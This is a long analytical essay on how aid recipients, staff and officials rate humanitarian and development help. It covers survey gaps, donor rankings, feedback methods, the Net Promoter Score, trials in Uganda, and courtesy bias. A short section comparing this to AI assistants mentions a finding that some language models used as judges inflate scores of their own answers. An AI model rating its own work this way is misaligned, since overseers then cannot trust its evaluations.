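In the next round, the wording for recipients and staff was almost identical, at least in Afghanistan. Ground Truth Solutions' *Afghanistan* (2019) gives averages of 3.2 for recipients and 4.2 for staff. The gap was still 1.0 point, down from 1.4, so the earlier difference in wording probably wasn't its main cause.

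The staff samples are a bigger weakness. For the Afghan survey, Ground Truth Solutions approached 18 organisations, and the 11 that took part each sent the online questionnaire to a convenience sample of their own staff, chosen because they were easy to reach. Of those who gave their role, 43% worked at headquarters rather than in the field. Nobody knows whether the 228 people who replied were typical. The exact size of the gap is therefore not very reliable, but haphazard samples would be unlikely to err in the same direction in all six countries by chance.

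In the second round, the share of recipients who thought aid went to the neediest ranged from 17% in Lebanon to 72% in Bangladesh, according to the OECD's *Humanitarian assistance leaves some of the most vulnerable behind*. Among staff, it ranged from 80% to 92%.

### What people still needed

Ground Truth Solutions' *Grand Bargain* (2019) describes that second round, which took place in 2018 and added Bangladesh to the original six countries. In total, 4,971 recipients and 1,509 staff took part. The OECD's *Humanitarian assistance improves conditions but does not cover all basic needs* reports that, on average, 26% of recipients said that aid mostly or completely met their most important needs, while 51% said that it met them "not very much" or not at all. The unmet needs people named most often were cash, food and health care.

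The contrast with staff was sharpest in Bangladesh, where only 24% of the interviewed Rohingya refugees living in camps near Cox's Bazar said their needs were met. In Ground Truth Solutions' *Survey of humanitarian staff in Bangladesh* (2019), 70% of staff said aid covered the most important needs of the people affected.

Some of those staff were also thinking of Bangladeshis living near the camps, whom their organisations served too. Among staff whose organisations served only the Rohingya, the figure was 55%. This comparison is fairer and reduces the gap from 46 points to 31, but it rests on just 34 people. They came from a snowball sample, in which organisations passed the questionnaire along to one another.

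The refugees' use of the aid supports their side of the argument. In the same round, 43% of the Rohingya respondents reported selling aid items for cash. People who sell aid at a discount usually needed something else more, though the aid wasn't necessarily worthless to them, as with the family that sold its food parcel to buy medicine.

The share of staff across the surveyed countries who said that cash mostly or always leads to better outcomes than other kinds of aid fell from 76% in 2017 to 52% in 2018. Recipients who got cash were mostly satisfied with it, and more so than before. The two groups answered different questions, and staff may know about harms that satisfied recipients don't see. Some staff in Bangladesh worried about corruption and misuse, while others pointed out that cash would spare refugees from having to sell their rations.

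Staff also criticized parts of the aid system. In Bangladesh, 14% of them said that aid workers did not treat people with respect, compared with 8% of the refugees. Almost half the staff across the seven countries were unhappy with the balance between emergency funding and longer-term solutions, and staff gave their lowest marks to how well donors' reporting requirements fit together. They tended to be critical of the things that made their own work harder and more satisfied with what reached recipients.

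### More recent figures

Ground Truth Solutions wrote in its *Annual Report 2021* that staff still gave a more positive account than recipients on most measures, and that the gap had not changed since its first surveys nearly a decade earlier.

ALNAP, a network that reviews the whole humanitarian system every few years, published the newest comparison in its September 2026 *State of the Humanitarian System*. According to the Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less*, 67% of practitioners in 2025 rated their targeting of the people in most urgent need as good or excellent, while 51% of recipients agreed. Only 53% of recipients said the aid met their most important needs.

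The 16-point gap is smaller than many of the 2018 gaps, but the questions and samples were different, so this doesn't show that the two sides are converging. In its questionnaire for practitioners, *SOHS 6th edition* (2025), ALNAP told them to answer about one specific emergency response. A person free to choose the response may well pick one that went better than average.

The 53% looks high given the funding available. The Lowy Institute reports that funding per person targeted fell from $178 in 2021 to $90 in 2025, while the estimated cost of meeting one person's needs rose to about $255. About 80% of the food rations that the World Food Programme distributed in 2024 did not meet nutritional needs. Some families have other income, which may explain part of the high figure. Courtesy bias, the tendency to give kinder answers than one believes, may explain some of the rest.

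The CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* draws on data from more than 200 organisations verified against the Core Humanitarian Standard, a shared set of commitments to people in crises. It concludes that accountability to those people is fundamentally a question of power. If so, telling staff what recipients think will not change much by itself. One aid worker in Bangladesh had written that feedback was welcome but "not always actionable because of pre-agreed donor requirements".

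### Asking governments about donors

AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, surveys government officials and business and civil society leaders in low- and middle-income countries. They score how helpful each aid donor was in carrying out policy changes. These leaders deal with several donors at once and can compare them, but they can't speak for the households the aid is meant to reach.

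The Quality of Official Development Assistance index (QuODA), which the Center for Global Development built with the Brookings Institution, is the natural comparison for recipients' answers. The Center explains that its experts score donors on whether they keep commitments that, on the available evidence, lead to better results. The experts don't ask anyone in the receiving country how helpful a donor was.

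Green (2018), in *How can we rate aid donors?*, compared QuODA with AidData's ranking. New Zealand came top of QuODA but was missing from AidData's ranking, which left out donors rated by fewer than 30 of the 3,500 leaders. Multilateral bodies, which pool money from many countries, took most of the top places for helpfulness. The United States was the highest-placed single country, at eighth.

Green suggested a few reasons for the difference. Multilateral bodies are larger and more visible to the people answering, and they may be better at advice and dialogue. QuODA also measures the quality of aid in general, while AidData asked about help with reforms. This last reason may account for much of the difference, in which case both rankings could be right. A donor could also score well on QuODA for good practices that officials never notice, or be popular with officials because it asks few questions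 about where the money went.

Both exercises have continued. *QuODA brief 2021* (Mitchell, Calleja and Hughes, 2021) covers 29 countries and 20 multilateral agencies. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, ranked first, according to Financial Nigeria's *New report ranks IFAD first in global development aid*. *Listening to Leaders 2025 Executive Summary* (AidData, 2025) reports that the established multilateral agencies and rich-country donors still led on helpfulness in AidData's 2024 survey.

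This comparison shows how much a ranking can depend on who answers. It cannot show that donors overrate their help, because neither source includes donors' opinions of themselves.

The clearest example is AidData's first survey, in 2014, which told people to score only donors they had worked with. The Center for Global Development's *Ranking Aid Donors, Revisited* (2015) examined the effects of that rule. Of the 54,990 people on AidData's list, 6,731 replied. Gavi, which funds vaccines in poor countries, got the best score for the usefulness of its advice, 4.04 out of 5, from 14 people. The World Bank got 3.70 from 1,468 people. Luxembourg's development agency came just behind the World Bank, based on 18 answers.

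The Center for Global Development then tried counting everyone who couldn't rate a donor as if they had given it the lowest possible score. It moved the scale from 1–5 to 0–4, so that "cannot rate" became zero. Leaving aside the weights that AidData used, the sums for the two donors are roughly

Gavi: 14 × 3.04 / 6,731 ≈ 0.006

World Bank: 1,468 × 2.70 / 6,731 ≈ 0.59

On usefulness, Gavi, the Luxembourg agency and the Finnish embassy all dropped from near the top of the table into the bottom twenty.

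The Center for Global Development was careful not to call the new ranking the right one. Doing so would be unfair to Gavi, since an official who handles roads has no reason to deal with a vaccine fund. The original average measures how useful a donor was to the people who worked with it, while the recalculated one mostly measures how many people worked with it. Someone deciding which donor to learn from wants the original average, but someone asking which donor's advice helps the most officials needs both. AidData has since reported helpfulness separately from the share of leaders who worked with each donor, which its *Sub Saharan Africa Listening to Leaders 2024 Survey* calls the donor's "footprint". That seems better than combining the two in one number.

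### Does a gap mean that providers are wrong?

When staff give a score of 4.2 and recipients give 3.2, the gap shows that staff have a false picture of their own work only if several other premises are true. Those premises hold better for some questions than for others.

Staff and recipients' answers are only comparable if both groups are judging the same help. The Afghan recipients had received aid from a wide variety of agencies, while the staff came from 11 organisations. Those 11 could be good organisations in a bad system, in which case both groups would be right. In 2018 Ground Truth Solutions changed some of its questions to Afghan staff to ask about their own organisation instead of the aid system in general. Staff scores on those topics went up, and Ground Truth Solutions thinks the new wording may be part of the reason, which would suggest that people think better of their own employer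 than of the system it belongs to.

The two sides also have to mean the same thing by their words, and the OECD argues that they often don't when they talk about the people "who need it most". Agencies divide emergency aid into 11 sectors, such as food or shelter, and choose whom to help within their own mandates. If an aid worker's agency serves refugees and she has found the hungriest of them, she can truthfully say that aid goes to the neediest, even though a refugee who knows a hungrier old woman in the next village, who isn't a refugee, can truthfully disagree. The OECD regards this as a failing of the system, and it probably is. But better information about her own programme would not correct the aid worker's mistake, if she made one, because the mistake was to consider only the people her agency serves.

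Both groups may also have reasons to answer insincerely. Staff have careers to protect, and recipients may be polite or exaggerate their needs in the hope of getting more aid. Interviewers in Afghanistan explained that the answers wouldn't affect anyone's aid, but some people still expected help or took the interviewers for agency or government staff. The gap would look smaller than it is if recipients were being polite, and larger if they were exaggerating their needs. Across the 2018 countries, recipients gave an average of 3.8 for being treated with respect and 2.4 for whether aid helped them become self-reliant. They weren't giving every question the same answer, but people who were polite about the staff and wanted more aid would be expected to answer this way too.

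Recipients also have to be in a better position to know. Each family is the best authority on its own needs. It has more trouble judging who else in the district goes without, because it sees its neighbours but not the agency's lists. Most recipients don't know how agencies choose people. Ground Truth Solutions reported that, in separate surveys about cash programmes, this was true of 88% of recipients in Kenya, more than 85% in Afghanistan and Dominica, and 61% in Turkey. Recipients who don't know the criteria can't easily tell favouritism from a rule that nobody explained. In Somalia, up to 85% of those who thought aid was unfairly shared out blamed corruption or other bias. They may well be right, but their answers alone can't establish it. However, everyone interviewed had received some aid, so the complaints don't include those of people whom agencies had missed altogether.

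Even an accurate, well-informed complaint may not show how much the aid helped. In Lebanon, the main cash programme paid a family of five up to $175 a month, when the estimated minimum for survival was $435. A family that got $175 could correctly say that it did not cover their needs and still be much better off than without it. The question measures whether needs remain, not how far the aid reduced them. Events outside the programme also affect the answers. Between the two rounds, the share of people in Lebanon who said aid didn't meet their needs rose from 59% to 79%, although large cash programmes were maturing. The OECD links this partly to growing tension between Syrian refugees and their Lebanese hosts. In Haiti, satisfaction rose from 11% to 55% while funding fell, which the OECD attributes partly to better coordination after a slow start.

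Judged this way, the most often quoted gap, over whether aid reaches the neediest, is rather weak evidence that staff are mistaken. The gap over needs is stronger evidence, especially in Bangladesh, where the refugees were describing their own households and many were selling the aid they had been given.

Complaints provide a more direct test, because people who have complained know whether they got a response. In the short summary of the 2018 round, Ground Truth Solutions' *Grand Bargain*, 93% of staff expected that people who complained to their organisation would get a response. Recipients who had complained split 58% to 42% on whether they had received one. The summary adds that they "rarely hear back", which fits only if the 58% are the people who got no response. The Afghan results support this reading, since more than half of the 159 people who had complained said they had received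 no response, while 88% of staff believed that complainants would mostly or always get one.

Even this test is imperfect, because agencies can't answer complaints they never received. Of the Afghans who had complained, 38% had gone to the district authority and 19% had used traditional mediation, often alongside other routes. But 59% had petitioned in person and 26% had used a call centre, and it would take a great many misdirected complaints to explain the gap between what staff expected and what people experienced. Staff who promise replies to complaints may also be unaware that many recipients, including 55% in Afghanistan, don't know how to complain. Most people in the seven countries preferred to complain face to face, while agencies put much of their effort into helplines.

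Perhaps the most worrying answer came from the first round, when staff said whether they had enough information about how recipients saw aid. Country averages ran from 3.6 to 4.2, so staff were confident that they did, even though they disagreed with recipients on most other questions. What recipients think is the one subject recipients can't be wrong about. Staff may have known that recipients disagreed and kept their own views, so this doesn't prove that they misunderstood what recipients thought. A better test would ask staff to predict recipients' answers before seeing them.

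### What carries over to AI assistants

An AI company resembles an aid agency in some of these respects. Its staff decide what counts as success, and they may be right by their own standard but miss people whose needs fall outside it, as the refugee agency missed the old woman in the next village. A company that tests an assistant on drafting letters can correctly report that the letters are excellent and never learn that many tenants needed advice to phone a lawyer.

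AidData's trouble with "cannot rate" has a close counterpart in surveys of an assistant's current users. Suppose 100 tenants try an assistant, and 60 get useless advice and never open it again. The other 40 stay and rate it 4.5 out of 5 in a survey. That rating is accurate for the people who answered, but the company would be badly mistaken to apply it to everyone who had asked for help. It would also be wrong to count every user who leaves as a zero, since some may have got what they needed and had no reason to return. The company would have to find the people who left and ask them.

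That ambiguity arises because users, unlike a Rohingya family in a camp, can leave. A tenant who can switch assistants also has less reason to flatter the one she uses, because she loses nothing by criticizing it. Her position is closer to the family's when a government office makes an assistant the only way to get help.

Raters aren't much like aid staff, and unlike donors, who pay for the help and want to hear that it worked, they are paid whether the answer is good or bad. When a rater's score differs from what a user would say, it is more likely because the rater doesn't know the user's circumstances than because of self-interest. So the aid surveys give no reason to expect raters to be too generous. The surveys are more relevant to a company's own employees, and perhaps to a company that uses its own model as the judge, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that some models inflate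 the scores of their own answers.

AI companies also see much more of what happens than aid agencies do. Somebody had to go to the camps and ask to find out that 43% of Rohingya respondents were selling aid items. An AI company can see from its conversation records that the tenant asked for the letter four times, or came back a week later with a court summons. But those records won't include her showing the draft to her brother and him telling her to throw it away and ring her uncle.

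## How constituent feedback works and whether it improves services

Constituent feedback is regular, structured questioning of the people a service is for, followed by action and a report back to them. Keystone Accountability, a consultancy that helps organisations learn from the people they serve, teaches a form of it called Constituent Voice. An organisation using this method asks people a few questions at regular intervals, tells them what it heard, changes something and asks again. Keystone's consultants think that a survey rarely changes anything by itself. Ground Truth Solutions, whose surveys found a wide gap between the views of aid staff and recipients, grew out of Keystone and became independent of it.

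The method's manual, Keystone Accountability's *Constituent Voice* (2013), borrows from the customer satisfaction industry and from the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman observed that some people who are unhappy with an organisation stay and try to improve it instead of leaving, which he called voice. Voice matters most to people who can't leave, such as a family that gets its food from the only agency in its camp.

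### The five stages

Suppose a housing charity writes letters for tenants who are in trouble with their landlords. In the first stage, design, its staff spell out how the letters are supposed to lead to secure homes. They then draft questions together with some of the tenants who will answer them. Keystone sorts the questions into four dimensions, which for this charity might look like this:

| Dimension | What it covers | A question for tenants |
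|---|---|---|
| Importance | Whether the service matters in the person's life | How much does help with letters matter to you? |
| Quality of service | How a particular contact went | Did you get your letter in time? |
| Quality of relationship | Trust, fairness, having a say, growing more able to act for oneself | Do our staff treat you fairly? |
| Outcomes | What has changed | Is your home more secure because of us? |

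Tenants can answer the first three questions from experience. The outcome question is harder. To judge whether something happened "because of us," they have to guess what would have happened without the letter. Keystone treats the answers as one kind of evidence about outcomes and recommends combining them with other measures.

The second stage is collecting the answers. Long questionnaires tire respondents and overwhelm staff, who then leave the data unused, so Keystone limits each survey to between three and five questions. An organisation with a list of 15 to 25 questions rotates them so that each gets enough answers over time. About every 18 to 24 months, an independent researcher may run a longer survey.

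The charity also has to decide who asks the questions and whether to record names. Recording names lets it check whether tenants who complained in March had lost their homes by June, but tenants are more likely to be frank if they are anonymous. To test how much the asker matters, Keystone and a company that was its client each ran the same household survey at the same time in 12 Tanzanian villages, with randomly chosen respondents and a promise of anonymity. The company's interviewers got answers that were 30 percent more positive on questions where one would expect courtesy bias, such as whether the company was fair. The two sets of answers to factual questions, such as which benefits people had received, were indistinguishable. Keystone expects the bias to shrink as people learn that frank answers lead to improvements. That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because it compared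 interviewers at a single point in time.

In the third stage, analysis, staff split the answers by group and compare them with other records and with answers from similar organisations. A gap between groups is a reason to ask more questions. At an American anti-poverty organisation, women gave lower scores than men, although its records suggested that both benefited equally. After talking to participants, staff suspected that the men gave high scores to impress the volunteers who helped them.

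Keystone considers the fourth stage, closing the loop, the most important. In this stage, an organisation reports the answers to the people who gave them and asks what they meant. For example, workers on a tree plantation gave their employer high marks for satisfaction but low marks for fairness. When asked why, they explained that they were "satisfied" because they needed the job and had no other, and that the company often treated them unfairly. Further questions brought out specific grievances. Keystone reports that arson in the company's forests fell significantly after the company dealt with these grievances, but there was no comparison plantation, so something else may have reduced the arson.

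In the last stage, course correction, the organisation changes something and uses the next short survey to check whether people noticed. *Cultivating Voice in Relationships*, a guide from the business and human rights centre Shift, estimates that designing and testing a first full round takes three to four months. After that, an organisation can repeat the round every quarter or more often.

Keystone Accountability calls all this "a tool to manage performance rather than a form of evaluation". A manager wants to know quickly where to look and can tolerate some error, because the next round will probably expose it, whereas an evaluator wants to know what difference the service made. The method is also meant to change the service while measuring it, which is good for the tenants but makes it hard to work out what the letters alone achieved. The manual accepts that randomised comparisons can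 show which effects an organisation is causing, but objects that they are expensive and don't supply a steady flow of data. It also suggests that an organisation can identify causes over time by using its feedback scores and other investigations to rule out rival explanations, though this wouldn't rule out explanations that nobody thought to check.

### What the Net Promoter Score leaves out

Keystone often summarises the answers with the Net Promoter Score, which companies developed to measure customer loyalty. People usually rate how likely they are to recommend the service from 0 to 10, though Keystone applies the same arithmetic to other questions. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passive or neutral, and those who answer 6 or less are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors.

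Suppose 100 tenants answer, and 50 are promoters, 30 are neutral and 20 are detractors. The score is 50 − 20 = +30. But very different sets of answers give the same score:

| Promoters | Neutral | Detractors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | +30 |
| 30 | 70 | 0 | +30 |
| 65 | 0 | 35 | +30 |

Nobody in the second row is a detractor, while in the third row more than a third of the tenants are.

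The score also ignores differences within each band. If the 20 detractors had all answered 0 because the letters got them evicted, and the charity improved the letters enough that all 20 now answered 6, the score would still be +30. If ten people moved from 6 to 7 instead, it would rise to +40. A manager can therefore raise the score more easily by helping mildly dissatisfied tenants than by helping the angriest, which is a bad incentive for a housing charity.

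Keystone defends the wide detractor band by saying that people who answer in the middle of the scale, or just above it, are usually being polite about a bad experience. The evidence from the Tanzanian villages makes this plausible. But politeness probably varies between countries and between services, and the cut-off is always 6.

The score also depends on how a survey counts people who don't answer. Some companies count them as detractors to push themselves to get more replies. If the charity had asked 200 tenants and only 100 had replied, this rule would turn its +30 into (50 − 120) / 200, or −35. The Center for Global Development's recount of the donor rankings had a similarly drastic effect by giving the lowest score to everyone who couldn't rate a donor. Shift expects 50% to 80% of people to answer surveys this short, so the choice of rule can affect the score more than the respondents'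 answers do.

Scores from small groups also vary more by chance. A sample chart in Shift's guide shows 61 women giving an organisation +43 for fairness and 59 men giving it +27. If these were random samples from two groups who felt the same, a gap of at least 16 points would appear roughly a quarter of the time. It would be sensible to ask the women and men about such a gap, as Keystone would, but not to present it as a finding in an annual report.

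### Feedback as a predictor

Keystone hopes that feedback can predict development outcomes the way it believes customer loyalty predicts profits. The analogy is somewhat imperfect, because loyal customers produce the profit themselves by coming back to buy more. Asking customers about loyalty partly means asking what they plan to do, but tenants can't avoid eviction just by planning to.

The best-known evidence comes from an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that describes two studies. Its authors include leaders of Pace Center for Girls, a charity the article presents as an example of good listening, and they write that feedback can reveal "causal links to past outcomes". The researchers who conducted the studies are more cautious in their own accounts.

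The Center for Employment Opportunities, which gives temporary jobs to people leaving prison and helps them find permanent ones, has surveyed participants by text message since 2016. According to one study, people who responded during their first four weeks were more likely to have met their goals for job search and placement three and six months later, whatever they answered.

Researchers at MDRC, a nonprofit that evaluates social programmes, did the analysis. One of them, Alissa Stover, said in the MDRC interview *How Can Data Science Tools Better Represent Participant Experiences?* that people who replied were 5 to 15 percent more likely to be employed 90 and 180 days after the programme than people who never replied. If 40% of those who never replied had jobs, then 42% to 46% of those who replied would have had them, or 45% to 55% if Stover meant percentage points. She said the result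 was "not causal".

The reason is that people who answered were already more engaged in the programme and faced fewer obstacles to progress, as Yang and Stover (2022) found in *Putting Lived Experience at the Center of Data Science*. Someone with a settled address, a working phone and some confidence about the future is more likely both to answer a text and to get a job. Making everyone answer would not remove the obstacles the others face. The timing of the texts can also create a link between answering and employment, because the Center sends some of them when participants hand in their first payslips, which only people who have found work receive. Looking only at the first four weeks, as the article does, should remove most of this timing effect.

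The answers were much less informative, because nearly everyone who replied was full of praise. Yang and Stover suspect courtesy bias. The Center's director of learning, Ahmed Whitt, told MDRC that participants who were asked about the whole programme tended to rate the stage they had reached instead. In interviews, participants said they didn't want to give feedback that the Center wouldn't act on. One had asked for equipment and got something that wasn't quite right, but kept answering because the Center had tried.

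The prediction can still be useful. If someone ignores the first few texts, a job coach can ring them while there is time to help. The coach doesn't need to know why silence goes with unemployment, but a charity needs to know if it hopes to get more people into work by sending more surveys.

The article's other example is a study by RTI International, a research institute, reported in *Employment Social Enterprise Evaluation* (Glennie, Laird and colleagues, 2021). The study covers four social enterprises, one in Oregon, one in California and two in Washington State, though the article presents it as an evaluation of a single Californian one. All four gave paid work and support to people with trouble finding jobs, many of whom had been homeless or in prison. About a third of the way through the programme, workers filled in a survey that the researchers reduced to 14 measures, such as feeling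 connected to staff or being afraid of failing in another job. The researchers then compared the answers with how workers left the enterprise and with their work and wages 18 months after they started.

Workers who felt connected to staff and didn't fear failing elsewhere were the most likely to leave for a good reason, such as a job or a course. For the results at 18 months, the article singles out feeling respected by staff as the strongest predictor. That is true of only one of the three results that Glennie and colleagues examined:

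| Result at 18 months | Measure that best predicted it | How strongly respect predicted it (effect size) |
|---|---|---|
| Having a job | Respect from staff | 0.34 |
| Working at least 30 hours a week | General satisfaction | 0.01 |
| Wages | How often the worker dealt with the enterprise | 0.09 |

Glennie and colleagues count an effect size of 0.2 or more as notable. By that standard, respect mattered for whether people had a job but hardly at all for their hours or pay.

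Even the link between feeling respected and having a job is uncertain. Respect was the only one of the 14 measures with a statistically significant link to employment, at the usual 5% threshold. If none of the measures were really connected with employment, and they were independent of one another, there would still be about a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one passing that threshold. Nearly everyone also felt respected, with an average of 4.78 out of 5, so the result depends on the few who didn't. The survey also missed the 41% of workers who left before it took place. Only 36% of them left for a good reason, compared with 63% of those who took the survey, so the study has no feedback from many of the people who did worst.

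Workers' answers to the usual Net Promoter question, how likely they were to recommend the enterprise, predicted none of the results, with effect sizes from 0.00 to 0.08. The average answer was 9.1 out of 10, which left little room for differences between workers, but this problem is common when grateful or polite people answer the question.

The study includes a randomised trial, but its feedback results don't establish causation. At two of the enterprises, job offers were made at random. At the other two, the researchers statistically matched workers with similar people who hadn't worked there. After 18 months, 60% of the enterprise group had jobs, compared with 49% of the comparison group, which is good evidence that the enterprises helped. The feedback analysis, however, compares workers inside the enterprises with each other, and nobody was randomly assigned to be respected. A cheerful,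 punctual worker may get on better with supervisors and also impress the next employer. Glennie and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race and obstacles to work, but these don't capture how easy someone is to work with. They nonetheless write in their summary that feeling respected "increased the likelihood" of having a job, which goes further than the analysis allows.

One enterprise, Goodwill of Silicon Valley, acted on the results anyway. Its Pablo Gaxiola explains in Wilderson, Gaxiola and Laird's *Using Feedback as an Evaluation and Capacity-Building Tool* that it brought former workers back to meet current ones, who could then see that people like them had found jobs. This was inexpensive, kind and worth trying. Whether it helped anyone get a job depends on whether fear was holding the workers back or they were right to expect to struggle.

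### Whether acting on feedback improves outcomes

Feedback that predicts nothing can still help a charity improve. If every tenant complains about the same mistake in its letters, for instance, the charity can fix it. To find out whether listening to feedback and acting on it makes people better off, researchers have to compare places where this happens with similar places where it doesn't.

Most of the success stories have no such comparison. Pace's article describes a council of girls and adults in Broward County, Florida, that looked into why girls were being detained for missing court dates. The council pushed for helplines and travel tips, and the following year the number of girls detained for this reason fell by 27%. These measures fit the problem well, so they may have helped, but a new judge or fewer arrests could also explain a single year's change in one county.

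The most famous rigorous test was a randomised trial with 50 health centres in rural Uganda, reported by Björkman and Svensson (2009) in *Power to the People*. In the communities chosen for the programme, local organisations held two rounds of village meetings. They told people about their own health centre, including what patients thought of it, and encouraged them to hold its staff to account. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, this kind of information can cover how often staff are absent, how often medicines run out and how the centre compares with others. The hope is that people who know their clinic is unusually bad will press it to improve.

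A year later, the communities in the programme were monitoring their health centres more closely, and the health workers seemed to be trying harder. More people used the centres, babies weighed more, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower than in the comparison communities. Very few programmes save that many children, especially ones that consist mostly of meetings.

A much bigger trial followed between 2014 and 2017, reported in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026). The researchers modelled the programme closely on Björkman and Svensson's, but it covered 376 health centres in 16 districts, and they surveyed more than 14,000 households in three waves. Health workers' behaviour improved modestly, but the programme had no detectable effect on how many people used the centres, on child deaths or on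 other measures of health.

| | Björkman and Svensson | Raffler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Health centres | 50 | 376 |
| Community monitoring | Increased | No evidence of an increase |
| Health workers' behaviour | Appeared to improve | Improved modestly |
| Use of health centres | Increased | No effect |
| Child deaths | Fell by about a third | No effect |

Raffler and colleagues stress how healthy people already were. Child mortality in Uganda had fallen sharply between the trials, so better clinics had fewer deaths left to prevent. Pressure from villagers may get staff to turn up and vaccinate children, but it can't prevent deaths when that would take equipment or specialists the clinic has never had.

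This probably explains part of the difference, but it doesn't easily explain why people in the later trial didn't monitor their clinics more. The programme was supposed to improve health by first getting villagers to put pressure on their clinics, and that first step failed. Perhaps people with better clinics see less reason to complain. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation involved in the trial, attributes the small changes in health workers' behaviour to information combined with more oversight. So the workers may have responded to being watched by outsiders rather than to their patients.

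Chance may also have played a part. A trial with only 50 health centres can usually detect only large effects, so any effect it finds is more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. The later trial had over seven times as many centres and deserves more weight, at least for predicting what such a programme would do in Uganda today. But it doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong for the villages and period Björkman and Svensson studied.

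Neither trial tested Constituent Voice. In Uganda, outsiders informed villagers and hoped they would press health workers who hadn't asked for feedback. In Constituent Voice, the provider asks the questions and has at least said it wants to act on the answers. The later trial is evidence against the idea that information alone will lead people to demand better services. It is weaker evidence about a housing charity whose director reads the tenants' answers every month and can change the letters the same day.

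A funder that already believed in listening supported the research that comes closest to testing feedback with willing providers. The Fund for Shared Insight, a group of American foundations that ran from 2014 to 2026, aimed to get funders to listen more (Belanger and Neuner, 2026). It helped pay for both the MDRC and the RTI studies. In 2019 it also funded six research teams to test whether charities that listen to clients and respond get better results. Huang (2025), who worked with the Fund, presents this research as a case for the practice in *Listening and Responding Lead to Better Outcomes*. But the MDRC and RTI teams measured whether feedback was associated with later success, which can't settle whether responding to feedback caused that success. A fairer test would take charities that all want to listen, randomly choose half to start a year before the rest, and compare what happens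 to their clients.

The later Ugandan trial also shows that recipients' verdicts can improve without their health improving. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019) reported small gains in both the quality of treatment and patients' satisfaction, so patients had reason to be more satisfied. But a health ministry that had asked only whether patients were happier would have counted the programme as a success, even though it had no detectable effect on how many children died.

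## When recipients misjudge how much they were helped

Asking recipients is a good way to measure helpfulness only if they know how much they were helped and say so honestly. Either condition can fail, even for someone like the tenant with the eviction letter, who knows her own situation better than any rater does.

### Politeness and fear

Courtesy bias, or answering too kindly, is likely to be strongest among people who depend on the provider and fear losing its help.

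The Center for Global Development's *A Poll of Education Officials in 35 Countries* describes a survey of more than 900 senior officials, most of them directors in education ministries or related agencies. They mostly praised donors and were content with the advice they got, especially on exams, textbooks and teachers. Private schools were the only topic on which a sizeable minority was unhappy with the advice. A majority thought aid was well directed, and most denied that reporting to donors was a burden. Officials whose projects rely on foreign money have good reason not to criticize donors to a Washington think tank, though these answers may be sincere.

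The researchers tried to get around this with choice experiments. They offered officials bundles of projects that differed in topic, funding and number of technical advisers, and asked which they would pick. Suppose one bundle offers $20 million for teacher training with no adviser, and another offers $12 million for the same training with one adviser. If officials split evenly between them, an adviser is worth about $8 million to them. Officials who want to be polite can't simply praise advisers, because choosing one means giving up money.

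The researchers estimated from 4,500 such choices that officials valued one adviser at about $8 million. Officials valued two advisers less than one, perhaps because they didn't want to settle disagreements between experts. Officials who were merely flattering donors would probably have welcomed the second adviser too, so the choices seem to reflect more than politeness. Still, the choices were hypothetical and the money wasn't the officials' own. They also show what officials want from the next project, not whether the last adviser was good, so they don't test the praise directly.

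The same project used forced choices to ask officials what schools are for, making them trade off basic skills for every child, a school place for every child, and raising dutiful citizens. The Center for Global Development reports that the officials did not see basic literacy as the core purpose of schools. *Understanding Education Policy Preferences* (Crawfurd, Hares and Minardi), a paper on these experiments, found that officials and donors differed in their goals, their beliefs about schools and their views on what would work. Someone who read only the praise could easily have missed how much the two groups disagreed.

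When people are afraid of the consequences of a particular answer, a technique called randomised response can help. Suppose an agency wants to know how many families had to pay a bribe to get their food. Each person privately tosses a coin and says "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth. If it lands tails, they answer honestly. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the agency can still work out the total. If *p* is the true share who paid a bribe, the share who say "yes" should be

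0.5 + 0.5*p*.

If 70% say "yes", then *p* is 40%. The coin tosses add noise, so in this example the agency needs about three and a half times as many people to match the precision of honest direct answers. The method fails if people don't trust the coin or don't follow the instructions.

Anonymity and outside interviewers are simpler remedies, and the survey in Tanzanian villages suggests that the choice of interviewer makes a real difference. But all these methods only get people to report what they believe, which may be wrong.

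### The alternative that nobody saw

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox spent more than a decade studying whether people can judge what a programme did for them. They used trials that assigned places at random, so they could compare participants' opinions with estimates of the programme's real effects.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox's most detailed case is a large American job training programme of the 1980s and 1990s, described in their early draft *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (2006). A trial of the programme randomly assigned 20,601 people at 16 sites, usually giving two thirds of them access. About 18 months later, interviewers asked those who had taken part in the programme whether it had helped them get a job or do better at work.

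Nobody can observe a single trainee's benefit, so the researchers estimated it in two ways. In one, they divided people into subgroups, such as younger and older adults, and measured how much more the trainees in each subgroup earned than similar people without access to the programme. If trainees judge well, the subgroups that gained most should be the most likely to say the programme helped.

The other method ranks the people in each group by earnings and compares those at the same rank. If the middle earner in the training group made $9,000 and the one in the comparison group made $8,000, the researchers would credit the middle trainee with a gain of $1,000. This works only if each person would have the same rank with or without training, which is a strong assumption.

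Neither method showed a consistent link between trainees' gains and their opinions of the programme. Under the ranking method, adult women's opinions did rise with their estimated gains, but for young men the relationship was reversed. Between 60% and 80% of trainees said the programme had helped, more or less regardless of how much they earned. Even among those who had earned nothing in the 18 months, more than half said so.

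Trainees seemed to rely on clues that were easier to see. They were more likely to credit the programme if they had received its expensive services, such as classroom training, if they were earning well, or if their earnings had risen since they joined. A rise in earnings is a misleading clue because people tend to sign up for training just after something has gone wrong. Suppose a woman normally earns $1,000 a month, loses most of her shifts, and enrols when she is down to $400. A year later she earns $1,050 and credits the programme with the whole $650 increase. If similar women without the training have recovered to $1,000, the programme raised her earnings by only $50. The tenant may reason in the same way, because people ask for help with a landlord when things are at their worst, and some of those disputes would have calmed down anyway.

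Trainees may have judged accurately but counted benefits that the researchers didn't measure, such as confidence, or a better job two years later. The estimates of individual gains were also rough, which makes any link between those gains and trainees' answers harder to detect. But if trainees had been judging accurately, it would be odd for their answers to follow these misleading clues so closely.

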